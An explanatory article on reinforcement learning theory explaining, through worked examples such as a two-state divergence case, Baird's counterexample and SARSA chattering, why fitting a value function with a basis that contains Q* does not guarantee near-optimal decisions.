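# Why fitting a value function with the right basis functions does not guarantee near-optimal decisions

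## Value functions, basis functions and the hope behind them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, receives a reward, and acts again in the new situation that results, to collect as much total reward as possible. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, solves the same kind of problem when the rules of the environment are known beforehand. Both rely heavily on value functions, which give the total reward expected from each situation onwards.

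Problems of realistic size have too many situations, or states, to list. Go on a 9×9 board, for example, has about 10³⁸ states (Geramifard, Walsh and colleagues, 2013, *A Tutorial on Linear Function Approximators for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*). Practitioners therefore choose a modest number of fixed functions, called basis functions, and look for the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the true values. Even when some weighted sum equals the true value function exactly, a standard method can fail to find either that sum or good decisions, contrary to what one would expect.

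### The model and its optimal values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′|s,a) of then moving to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To keep total reward finite, one either divides the interaction into episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon, or lets it run forever and multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

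Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out the standard definitions. V^π(s) is the expected total reward when policy π acts from state s. Q^π(s,a) is the expected total when action a comes first and π takes over afterwards. The highest values that any policy can reach are V*(s) and Q*(s,a), and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′), where the sum runs over s′ and V*(s′) is the largest Q*(s′,a′) over actions a′.

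The optimal value of an action, Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the best choices follow. Someone who has Q* can act optimally without a model of the environment by taking the action with the highest Q* in every state, which is the greedy policy for Q*.

Suppose a machine is either worn or sound. A sound machine earns 2 a day and stays sound. The owner of a worn machine can run it, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which earns nothing that day and succeeds with probability 3/4. Let the discount factor γ be 0.8. The sound machine is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If repairing is the best choice for a worn machine, its value v satisfies v = 0.8 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × v), which gives v = 7.5. Running the worn machine for one day and acting optimally from then on gives 1 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 7, so repairing is better. Q* therefore has three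 entries, which are 7 for running a worn machine, 7.5 for repairing it and 10 for running a sound one. An owner who never repairs a worn machine gets only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, which is less than 7 because this owner repeats the mistake every day instead of making it once.

### Basis functions and realizability

With d basis functions φ₁, …, φ_d and weights θ₁, …, θ_d, the fitted value of an action is

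Q̂(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

The span of the basis functions is the set of all functions that some choice of weights can produce. Realizability is the assumption that the target function, here usually Q*, lies in the span. For the machine, let φ₁ equal 1 everywhere, and let φ₂ equal 0 for running a worn machine, 1 for repairing it and 6 for running a sound one. The weights 7 and 0.5 then reproduce all three entries of Q*.

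Replacing three values with two weights saves little, but d can stay small while the number of states grows without limit. RL Theory's *Function Approximation*, a set of lecture notes, motivates this with a value function that varies smoothly over an interval of states, so that a few polynomials or splines can approximate it closely. The hope is then to find a method whose running time depends on the number of coefficients and the horizon, but not on the number of states. The notes treat the basis as a hint about the MDP. Every MDP has some basis for which the hint is correct (Q* itself would do, with d = 1), so realizability by itself excludes no MDP and only adds the information in the basis functions.

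Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, trace the idea of approximating value functions to work with polynomials by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in 1959. They describe the results since then as a mix of failures and successes, most notably Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. They say success requires a representation that can come close to the desired function, which realizability guarantees, and an effective algorithm for tuning its parameters, which realizability does not guarantee.

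### Why a close fit would be enough

Suppose that an estimate Q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that the greedy policy for Q̂ then falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any starting state. Their result sharpens and extends an earlier one by Dimitri Bertsekas.

The derivation is short. In state s, let a be a best action and b the action that the greedy policy takes. Since b looks at least as good as a,

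Q*(s,a) − ε ≤ Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q̂(s,b) ≤ Q*(s,b) + ε,

so a single choice of b over a costs at most 2ε, if optimal behaviour follows. It does not follow, because the greedy policy also chooses all the later actions. Write L(s) for the total loss from s. It is at most 2ε plus γ times the expected loss from the next state. Now take s to be the state with the largest loss, L. The next state cannot be worse, so L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). In an episode of H undiscounted steps the same reasoning gives 2εH.

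The machine example shows that this bound can be exact. Suppose an estimate assigns 7.25 to both actions for the worn machine and 10 to the sound machine, so that ε is 0.25. The two actions tie, and a greedy policy that breaks the tie by running the machine never repairs it. That policy collects 5 instead of the possible 7.5, a loss of 2.5, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.25/(1 − 0.8).

The argument holds however the estimate was obtained, and when ε is zero the loss is zero. But at γ = 0.99 the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200, so even an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 20. Measuring ε also requires knowing Q*. Singh and Yee suggest using δ instead, the largest change that one Bellman update makes anywhere in the estimate, because the estimate is within δ/(1 − γ) of Q*. More seriously for this subject, they say that their result does not address how to reach a good approximation, and that there were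 few guarantees that learning methods would reach one.

### Labels that the learner never receives

Ordinary regression suggests that reaching one should be easy. Suppose we had exact values of Q* at chosen states and actions. Each value gives one linear equation in the d weights, and d linearly independent equations determine them. In the machine example, the labels 7 and 7.5 for the worn machine give θ₁ = 7 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 7.5, so the weights are 7 and 0.5. The value of a sound machine is then 7 + 6 × 0.5 = 10, even though neither label came from a sound machine. With twenty basis functions, twenty suitable labels would be enough even for a billion states.

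The same principle holds when the labels are noisy, though more labels are needed. *Fundamental limits for linear function approximation* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) gives the standard rate for problems with a single decision: after n noisy labels, the squared error, averaged over the kind of inputs in the data, is of order d/n, where d is the number of basis functions. This rate does not depend on the number of possible inputs. In such one-step problems, known as bandits, the reward is itself a noisy label of the value being fitted, and realizability is enough for efficient learning.

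When a problem has more than one step, the data no longer contain labels for Q*. An owner who tries a repair observes a reward of 0 and the machine's condition the next morning, but not the repair's Q* value of 7.5. To get even a noisy sample of that value, the owner would have to act optimally on all the following days, which is what the owner is still trying to learn. Adding up the rewards from some other policy gives a label for a different function. For example, an owner who never repairs will record 5 for running a worn machine, where Q* is 7. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave this as the reason standard methods of function fitting do not carry over to dynamic programming. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise cites delayed consequences and the lack of labels as what separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where realizability-type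 assumptions suffice.

The common workaround is to build a label from the Bellman equation by adding the observed reward to γ times the *fitted* value at the next state. Q-learning uses the highest fitted value at that state, and SARSA uses the fitted value of the next action actually taken. Either way, the labels depend on the weights, so an error in the weights enters the labels and then feeds back into the weights. Regression theory assumes there is no such feedback.

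In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, Wen and Van Roy (2013) wrote that methods that fit value functions, such as SARSA, had no guarantee of reaching near-optimal decisions efficiently, even when the candidates were weighted sums of fixed basis functions and Q* was one of them. They also wrote that in approximate dynamic programming, where the model is available and the only difficulty is computation, earlier algorithms that fit a linear combination of basis functions had no guarantee of computing a near-optimal policy efficiently, even when the optimal value function was in the span. Their own algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, has such a guarantee for deterministic systems.

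For the broad case, there are proofs of failure, which are stronger evidence than a missing guarantee that a better analysis might supply. By 2022, Krishnamurthy could list several proofs that no method succeeds from realizability of Q* alone without exponentially many samples, but only two settings with positive results, both with deterministic transitions. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, find that the known algorithms for this assumption also need either a fully deterministic system or a minimum gap between the best action and the rest. Those that rely on the gap also need deterministic transitions or a simulator that can return to earlier states.

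### Four separate questions

The phrase "the method works" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from proving one and concluding another.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights converge for Q-learning with basis functions when a fixed policy supplies the data and those data represent the actions of every possible greedy policy strongly enough. They call this condition quite restrictive. For example, if the vector of basis functions has the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only for γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The limit solves the projected Bellman equation, meaning that the fitted function equals the best fit, within the span, to its own one-step update. If Q* is in the span, it always solves that equation, but it is guaranteed to be the only solution only when the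 condition holds. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) reports that Q-learning can diverge and that SARSA may not settle when it explores by the ε-greedy rule, but that SARSA does converge if its policy changes smoothly and slowly enough with the weights. The ε-greedy rule picks the action with the highest fitted value, except that with probability ε it picks a random action (this ε is unrelated to fitting error).

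The greedy policy depends only on the order of the fitted values within each state. For the worn machine, estimates of 70 and 75 lead to the same decision as 7 and 7.5, so the weights can grow without limit while every decision stays correct. The weights can also converge and give estimates of 7.3 for running and 7.2 for repairing, in which case the owner makes the wrong choice every day.

A method that converges in the limit can still need an impractical amount of data. Wen and Van Roy give a simple chain of states in which ε-greedy exploration needs exponentially many episodes, on average, to find the only reward. This happens even when a table stores every value separately, so fitting error is not the cause.

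Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, observe that "efficiency" in this field often refers only to the number of samples, and that computation gets less attention. A few hundred observations might be enough in principle to determine a good policy, but finding that policy could still require solving an optimisation problem for which nobody has a fast method.

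### Efficiency and access

A policy is near-optimal if its expected total reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. A method is efficient if the number of samples it needs to find such a policy is polynomial in d, H and one over the tolerance, regardless of the number of states. Efficiency refers to samples unless computing time is mentioned. In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) also allows polynomial growth with the number of actions, which matters because some hard examples use exponentially many actions. Wen and Van Roy instead count the episodes in which the reward falls short of the optimum by more than the tolerance. Under either definition, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth is what matters in practice. With d = H = 50, a method that needs dH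 episodes takes 2,500, while one that needs 2^d takes about 10¹⁵.

The number of samples needed also depends on how the learner may collect them. Under *online access*, the learner starts each episode in a state supplied by the environment and can only move on to the next state by taking an action. Under *local access*, it can also return to any state it has already visited and try a different action, like reloading a saved position in a computer game. With a *generative model*, which some authors call random or global access, it can sample the reward and next state for any state and action, visited or not.

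A generative model gives the planner the most freedom, but it is often the least realistic form of access. Yin and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot arm that moves objects, where a planner free to pick any positions and velocities will often choose physically impossible combinations, such as one object inside another. Saving and restoring a state that the simulator has already reached is much easier, and most simulators allow it. Online access is the hardest to work with. Ke and colleagues point out that with a random start and a large state space, a learner may never see the same state twice, so it cannot count on being able to repeat an experiment.

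As RL Theory's *Online Planning* explains, a method built for online access also runs with local access, and a method built for local access also runs with a generative model. So if no method can succeed efficiently with a generative model, none can with local or online access either.

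## Two states where fitted value iteration diverges from a correct answer

Fitted value iteration can fail even when the planner knows the whole model. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a problem with two states and one basis function in which one choice of weight gives V* exactly, but the algorithm moves away from that weight at every step.

Value iteration, the basic method of dynamic programming, keeps a table with one value per state. It repeatedly applies the Bellman update, which recomputes every entry from the Bellman equation using the current table, and the table converges to V*. Fitted value iteration replaces the table with a weighted sum of basis functions. Each iteration applies the Bellman update to the current estimates, then fits the weights to the updated values by least squares.

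### A weight that grows by 14 per cent a step

In the example, the first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Neither state offers a choice of action, and every reward is zero, so V* is zero in both states. The basis function equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. A weight θ gives the fitted values θ and 2θ, so θ = 0 reproduces V* exactly.

Suppose the current weight is θₜ. Both states lead to the second state, whose fitted value is 2θₜ, so both labels equal 2γθₜ. The next weight is the θ that minimises

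(θ − 2γθₜ)² + (2θ − 2γθₜ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ = 6γθₜ, so each iteration multiplies the weight by 6γ/5. The weight shrinks towards zero if γ is below 5/6 and grows without limit if γ is above 5/6, unless it starts at zero. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.14, and a run starting from θ = 1 goes as follows.

| Iteration | Weight θ | Fitted values | Label for both states |
|---|---|---|---|
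| 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 and 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.30 and 2.60 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 3.71 and 7.41 | 7.04 |
| 50 | 700 | 700 and 1,400 | 1,330 |

Value iteration with a table, started from the same values of 1 and 2, brings both entries down to about 0.15 after 50 iterations.

Each state here has only one action, so the diverging weight does not affect any decisions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy add that with several actions, the same procedure can produce poor policies even though the optimal value function is in the span of the basis functions. They compare their example with an earlier one by Bertsekas, in which the weights converge but give a poor estimate, although a close one was available.

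### The clash of norms

Each iteration consists of a Bellman update and a fit, and neither step increases the error under its own measure. For the Bellman update, that measure is the maximum norm, the largest error in any state. When there is one action, the new error in a state is γ times the average of the old errors at the possible next states, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. The update therefore multiplies the maximum norm of the error by at most γ, and the same bound holds when there are several actions. In the run above, the first update changes the errors from 1 and 2 to 1.9 and 1.9, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.9.

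Least squares then fits two equal labels with a function whose second value is always twice the first. The best fit is 1.14 and 2.28. The second value is 1.2 times each label, so with the discount of 0.95, the weight grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14.

A least-squares fit projects onto the span of the basis functions, and this projection cannot increase a vector's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the Bellman update increases the Euclidean norm of the error from 2.24 to 2.69, and the fit reduces it only to 2.55. Over the whole iteration, the error does not decrease in either the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm.

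Fitted value iteration diverges here because the labels fall outside the span of the basis functions, even though V* lies inside it. Linear Bellman completeness is the assumption that updating any weighted sum of the basis functions gives another such weighted sum. If it held, each full fit would be exact and this divergence could not occur.

One way to prevent divergence is to keep the maximum norm and restrict the fit. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a class of methods that includes k-nearest-neighbour averaging. As *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* explains, these "averagers" interpolate between values at a finite set of anchor points. Unlike the fit above, they never produce a value outside the range of the labels, so they cannot enlarge the maximum norm. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a similar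 result for state aggregation, where a single weight gives the value of every state in a group. If V* varies by at most ε within any group, their method converges to within ε/(1 − γ) of V*. With ε = 0 it finds V* exactly, and this holds for problems with decisions too. But the result requires each basis function to mark out one group of states, which a general basis does not do.

### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

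The other way out is to keep the basis functions and change the weight that each state's error has in the fit. Let the first state have a share p of the total weight and the second state the rest. The same calculation then gives

θₜ₊₁ = γ (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) θₜ.

With equal shares, each iteration again multiplies the weight by 6γ/5. A process that follows the transitions leaves the first state after one step and then stays in the second, so the long-run share of the first state is zero. With p = 0, each iteration multiplies the weight by γ, so the weight converges for every γ below 1.

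As γ approaches 1, the weight diverges at smaller values of p. The threshold is 2/11, or about 18 per cent, at γ = 0.95 and about 4 per cent at γ = 0.99. Following the policy is therefore not always enough to prevent divergence. If a learner at γ = 0.95 jumps back to the first state after every five transitions, and does not treat the jump as the end of an episode, then p is 1/5 and the weight still diverges, though slowly.

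Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that long-run weighting works for any fixed policy. They studied temporal-difference learning, which makes a small correction after each transition instead of a full fit over all states. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the weights change by

α [r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)] φ(s),

where V̂ is the current fitted value function and α is the step size. For a finite number of states, the theorem needs a policy that can get from every state to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. It also needs linearly independent basis functions and step sizes whose sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Under these conditions the weights converge with probability 1 to the only solution of the projected Bellman equation for that policy.

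The theorem also bounds the error of the limit by e/(1 − γ), where e is the smallest error that any choice of weights can reach. Both errors are root mean squares in which each state counts in proportion to its long-run frequency. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a sharper bound, which for this version of the method is e/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.95, the first bound is 20e and the second is about 3.2e. When a fixed policy is evaluated on its own data and its value function is in the span, e is zero and the limit is exact.

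The proof works because it measures both steps in the same norm, which weights each state by its long-run frequency. The fit is a projection in that norm, so it cannot increase the error. The Bellman update for a fixed policy replaces the error in each state with γ times the average error at the next state. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and if the current state follows the long-run frequencies, so does the next one. Averaging over next states therefore cannot increase the weighted mean square error. It follows that the update multiplies the error by at most γ, and so does the update followed by the fit.

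The theorem does not strictly apply to the two-state example, because the process never returns to the first state. It does apply if the second state leads back to the first with probability 1/10. V* is still zero, and the long-run frequencies of the two states become 1/11 and 10/11. At γ = 0.95, a full fit weighted by these frequencies multiplies θ by about 0.93, while a fit with equal weights multiplies it by 1.10.

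The 1997 paper also shows a converse, that for any way of drawing states that ignores the dynamics, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, there is a process with zero costs and a single basis function on which the method diverges. Since the long-run state frequencies are usually unknown beforehand, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy conclude that the only workable way to get the right weighting is to run or simulate the policy and update on the states it visits.

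### Correct equations and unstable iterations

Fitted value iteration can diverge even when the equation it is trying to solve has the correct solution. For a fixed policy, the projected Bellman equation is a system of linear equations in the weights. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that temporal-difference learning and repeated full fitting are two iterative methods for solving this system, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each to converge. With equal weights on the two states, the original example has the system (2.5 − 3γ)θ = 0. Its only solution is the correct one, θ = 0, except at γ = 5/6, where every θ is a solution. At γ = 0.95, solving the equation directly gives the right answer, but both iterations diverge from it. Reducing the step size α does not make temporal-difference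 learning converge, because each averaged step multiplies θ by 1 + 0.35α, which is above 1 for every positive α.

Wu and colleagues also show that convergence of one iteration does not imply convergence of the other. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a case with the same transitions as the two-state example, but with basis function values of 1 and −10 and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on the two states. At γ = 0.9, each full fit multiplies θ by about −4. The averaged small-step update with a step size of 0.1 takes θ to zero in one step.

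Leemon Baird's 1995 paper *Residual Algorithms* gives an example of the opposite kind. It has six states, all of which lead to the sixth, and every reward is zero. The fitted value is θ₀ + 2θᵢ for each of the first five states and 2θ₀ + θ₆ for the sixth. These seven weights can produce any six values, so the span contains every value function, including V*. A full fit would always be exact, and repeated fitting would converge as it does with a table. But if the weights are adjusted in small steps, with all six states updated equally often, they diverge when γ is close to 1.

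The shared weight θ₀ causes the divergence in Baird's example. Take γ = 0.99, and let every weight be 1 except θ₆, which is 10. The first five states have the value 3 and the sixth has the value 12, so the updates to the first five all increase θ₀. But θ₀ counts twice in the sixth state's value. After one sweep with a step size of 0.01, the five values have risen to 3.80 and the sixth to 12.88, so the gap has widened. A lack of expressive power does not explain this divergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy list the example among the counterexamples in which the algorithm chooses states without regard to the dynamics. A learner that followed the transitions would spend almost all its time in the sixth state.

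### Boyan and Moore's experiments

These examples are deliberately artificial and contain no meaningful decisions. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1995) reports experiments in which the same instability ruins the policy on ordinary control problems.

Their simplest problem is a walk across a unit square to a goal in the upper right corner. Each step moves 0.05 in one of four directions and has a cost of 0.5. The lowest total cost from position (x, y) is exactly 20 − 10x − 10y, so a linear function can represent it. They ran fitted value iteration on 256 randomly chosen positions. With linear regression, it took more than 500 iterations to reach the optimum, and they call this convergence "lucky" because the fits along the way were poor.

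Quadratic regression diverged, even though it can represent the same function and always fitted the labels more closely than linear regression. Early in the computation, the correct values are flat over most of the square and fall to zero near the goal. A quadratic that bends down at the goal must also underestimate the values in the opposite corner. Lower values are better, so the next Bellman update favours moving towards that corner, which lowers the estimates there further. The final policy led away from the goal.

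In a version of the square with two costly puddles, local regression also diverged reliably, even though it could fit the optimal cost function nearly perfectly. In the third problem, a car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Local regression converged on this problem, but a neural network did not. The network's failure is weaker evidence that a method can fail even when it can represent the optimal cost function, because that function has a jump in it and Boyan and Moore do not show that the network could represent it.

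Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, does not train on labels that depend on fitted values. It starts from the goal and adds a state to the training set only after a simulated run has confirmed the cost of reaching the goal from there. It assumes only that the approximator can represent the final cost function, and it found near-optimal policies on all three problems. All three are deterministic, so one run confirms a cost, but with random transitions each check would take many runs.

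### When the policy changes

The 1997 theorem covers evaluating one policy, which is not enough to improve on it. If the owner never repairs a worn machine, the data determine that θ₁ is 5 but do not determine θ₂, because the second basis function is zero for running a worn machine. The owner therefore does not know the value of a repair, which is needed to improve the policy.

Occasional random repairs would supply the missing data, but the theorem would still not apply. In control, the weights determine which action is greedy, the greedy action affects which states come up, and the frequencies of those states determine how much each state's error counts in the next fit. Each policy has its own norm in which the update and the fit both shrink the error. When the policy changes, a step that reduces the error in the old norm can increase it in the new one.

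The choice of weighting matters even for state aggregation, where the fit is stable under any weighting. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy derived bounds on the performance lost by the final policy. He found an advantage in weighting states by how often that policy visits them in the long run, but a planner does not know these frequencies until it knows the policy.

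Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that their analysis does not apply when greedy choices keep changing the policy. Convergence still follows if the policy eventually settles, but they point to examples where it never settles. Fairbank and Alonso, in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, later constructed cases where several major algorithms diverge while following a greedy policy.

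## SARSA: bounded weights without a settled policy

The convergence theorem for a fixed policy leaves open what happens when a learner changes its policy while still learning its values. SARSA, which Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan proposed in 1994, does both at once. Its name lists the ingredients of one update: a state s, an action a, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. With linear basis functions, the update is

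θ ← θ + α [r + γQ̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a)] φ(s,a),

where α is the step size. The learner usually picks a′ by the ε-greedy rule, using the current weights.

If the weights did not affect the choice of a′, SARSA would be temporal-difference learning on state-action pairs. The weights would converge to a single point that depends on the policy, called the policy's target. Under the ε-greedy rule, however, a tiny change in the weights can switch the greedy action by reversing the order of two fitted values, which also changes the data and the target. SARSA moves towards the target of its current policy but may switch to another policy before reaching it.

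### Two routes that share a weight

In 1996 Gordon described a small problem in which SARSA never settles. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche reran it with his settings (ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and α = 0.01) in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2023). Each episode starts with a choice between two routes, which itself earns no reward. One route leads to a state where the only action has a reward of −2, and the other leads to a state where the only action has a reward of −1. Either action ends the episode. Each route has its own weight, and a third weight gives the value of both later states.

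Suppose the learner takes the worse route in a fraction p of episodes. The shared weight then tends to −(1 + p). Each route's value tends to the value of the state it leads to, so both routes also tend to −(1 + p) and end in a tie, whichever route is greedy. All three weights tend to −1.05 if the better route is greedy (p = 0.05) and to −1.95 if the worse route is greedy (p = 0.95).

The greedy route gets 95 per cent of the updates, so its value follows the shared weight faster than the other route's value does. Suppose that all three weights are near −1.05 and random variation gives the worse route, which returns −2, a higher value than the better route, which returns −1. Most episodes now end with −2, so the shared weight falls. The worse route's value follows it down until the better route becomes greedy. The better route's value is also above the shared weight, so it falls in turn and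 the worse route becomes greedy again. While this alternation continues, the routes get about equal numbers of episodes and the shared weight moves towards −1.5. (Differential-inclusion analysis makes this kind of averaging between two policies precise.) At some point random variation lifts the shared weight above both routes' values while the better route is greedy. The better route's value then rises faster than the other, its lead widens, and the weights climb back towards −1.05, where the tie returns.

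This behaviour is called chattering. The weights stay bounded but keep crossing between regions with different greedy policies. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gordon found that a smaller discount factor or a decaying step size slows chattering but does not stop it.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives a similar example in which each policy's data make the other policy look strictly better. The learner chooses between a left path and a right path, each with two states. The left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1, for a total of 0, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The first state on each path shares a weight with the second state on the other path.

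A learner that always goes left collects a return of 0 from the first left state and 1 from the second. The first right state shares its estimated value with the second left state, so going right looks better. For the same reason, going left looks better to a learner that always goes right.

| Policy that supplies the data | Fitted value of going left | Fitted value of going right | Greedy choice |
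|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Always right | 3 | 2 | Left |

Young and Sutton fit these values to the total reward collected, so the oscillation does not come from targets that depend on fitted values. The fit is exact in every state that the current policy visits. All the errors are on the path the policy does not take, and the learner needs that path's value to decide whether to switch. SARSA with ε = 0.1 behaves the same way. When left is greedy, its targets are 0.06 for left and 0.90 for right. When right is greedy, they are 2.89 for left and 1.85 for right.

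In both examples, Q* lies outside the span of the basis because a single weight has to represent two different values. The examples show that SARSA need not settle on a policy, but they do not yet show that this can happen with a correct basis.

### A region that contains every target

Gordon later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that SARSA's weights converge to a bounded region with probability 1. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which every policy eventually ends the episode. The basis functions must be linearly independent, and the step sizes must meet the same conditions as in the theorem for a fixed policy. The learner may change its policy only between episodes.

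On average, one episode changes the weights from θ to θ − α(Aθ − b), where the matrix A and the vector b depend on the current policy. If the policy never changed, these steps would lead to that policy's target, the solution of Aθ = b. For a given ε there are finitely many ε-greedy policies, so some ball contains all their targets. Inside the ball, a step towards one target can lead away from another, and the weights may wander. When the weights are far enough outside the ball, the average step moves them back towards it, whichever of these policies is current.

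The proof depends on the policy changing only between episodes. The weights move only slightly within an episode, which is harmless while the policy is fixed. But if an ε-greedy policy were updated with the weights during the episode, even a slight move could change it completely.

Unlike SARSA, Q-learning can diverge, although the two updates differ only when the next action is exploratory. Gordon also proved his SARSA result for V(0), the update used in Tesauro's backgammon program, but the proof does not cover the program itself because its value function is not linear in the weights.

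The theorem does not give a useful size for the region. The radius in the proof depends on how much more A stretches some directions than others, so the region can be far larger than the distances between the targets. Gordon wrote that the bound is too loose to give much reason to believe that the fitted values are useful. The theorem also gives no information about the reward that the learner earns inside the region.

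Sutton's *Open Theoretical Questions in Reinforcement Learning* (1999) listed the convergence behaviour of SARSA among four open questions. Zhang and colleagues split this question into how the weights behave in the long run and why that behaviour should produce good performance. Gordon's theorem is a partial answer to the first part.

### Oscillation between good and bad policies

Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, divides the space of weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Approximate policy iteration computes the current policy's target weights, switches to the policy whose region contains them, and repeats. It settles only if it reaches a policy whose target weights lie in that policy's own region. Otherwise it eventually cycles, because there are finitely many policies.

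SARSA changes policy before its weights reach the target for its current policy, so the weights change direction as soon as they cross a boundary between policies. If the step sizes also shrink over time, the weights tend to converge to a point on the boundary while the policy keeps switching. A plot of the weights would look as if learning had finished. Bertsekas, in *Approximate Policy Iteration* (2010), uses "chattering" for this case in particular.

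His example, restated with rewards, has two states and one basis function, which equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. In the first state, the learner can try to stay, which nearly always succeeds and earns 1, or move to the second state, which earns 0. The second state always leads back to the first and earns 0. At γ = 0.9, the policy of staying is worth about 10 in the first state and 9 in the second. This policy rarely visits the second state, so the fitted weight is about 10 and the fitted values are about 10 and 20. Under these fitted values, moving looks worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and staying looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the learner switches to moving. The policy of moving earns nothing, so its fitted weight is 0 and staying looks better again. Policy iteration therefore alternates between the optimal policy and one that earns nothing.

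Known error bounds also get worse when the policy does not settle. Suppose the estimated values of every policy evaluated are within δ of its true values in every state. The loss is then at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) if the policy settles, but if it keeps changing, the bound for the policies that keep recurring is 2γδ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, these bounds are 38δ and 760δ. Bertsekas notes that the larger bound can be exact but tends to be pessimistic in practice. Both bounds require an accurate fit for every policy the method evaluates. Realizability of Q* does not guarantee this, because it only puts the optimal policy's values in the span of the basis functions.

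Tetris gives some evidence that the problem matters in practice. With a standard set of 22 basis functions, temporal-difference methods reached average scores of a few thousand. Random search over the weights of the same functions reached 600,000 to 900,000, so good weights existed and the fitting methods missed them. Bertsekas suspects oscillation between poor policies, but the scores do not establish the cause. Approximate linear programming and a policy-gradient method also scored only a few thousand, though neither alternates between evaluation and greedy improvement in this way. Random search also differs from the fitting methods because it looks for a high score instead of fitting values.

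State aggregation can prevent the oscillation if the weight of each state within its group does not depend on the policy. Raising a label then never lowers a fitted value. Bertsekas uses this to show that each new policy's fitted values are at least as good as the last, so policy iteration cannot cycle and must stop. Gordon's example also uses state aggregation, but the guarantee does not apply because SARSA weights each state by how often the current policy visits it.

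### Policies that change smoothly

Weights are a fixed point if they equal the target of the policy they produce, and SARSA could in principle settle there. As Zhang and colleagues report, de Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that a fixed point may not exist when the policy is ε-greedy. They also showed that at least one exists when the action probabilities change continuously with the fitted values. This follows from Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point.

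The usual continuous policy is softmax, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s,a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. With two actions, if one action's fitted value exceeds the other's by g, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)). The policy is nearly random at a high temperature and nearly greedy at a low one.

In the example with two paths, suppose the learner goes right with probability ρ. Fitting to the total rewards gives a value of 3ρ for left and 1 + ρ for right, a difference of 1 − 2ρ in favor of right. At any temperature, a softmax policy is consistent with its own fitted values only when ρ = 1/2. At this fixed point, the learner chooses each path half the time and earns 1 on average, while the right path always earns 2.

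Whether the learner reaches this point does depend on the temperature τ. Suppose it evaluates its policy fully, switches to the softmax policy for the new values, and repeats. A small change in ρ near 1/2 then produces a change of the opposite sign in the next ρ, 1/(2τ) times as large. The changes die out and the policy settles if τ is above 1/2, but if τ is below 1/2 they grow and the policy oscillates.

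Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup proved a general result of this kind in 2002. They assume that the probability of any action changes by at most C times the change in the weights, where C is the policy's Lipschitz constant. Their method evaluates each policy completely before changing to the next. If C is small enough, each round brings any two policies closer together, so the method converges to the same policy from every start.

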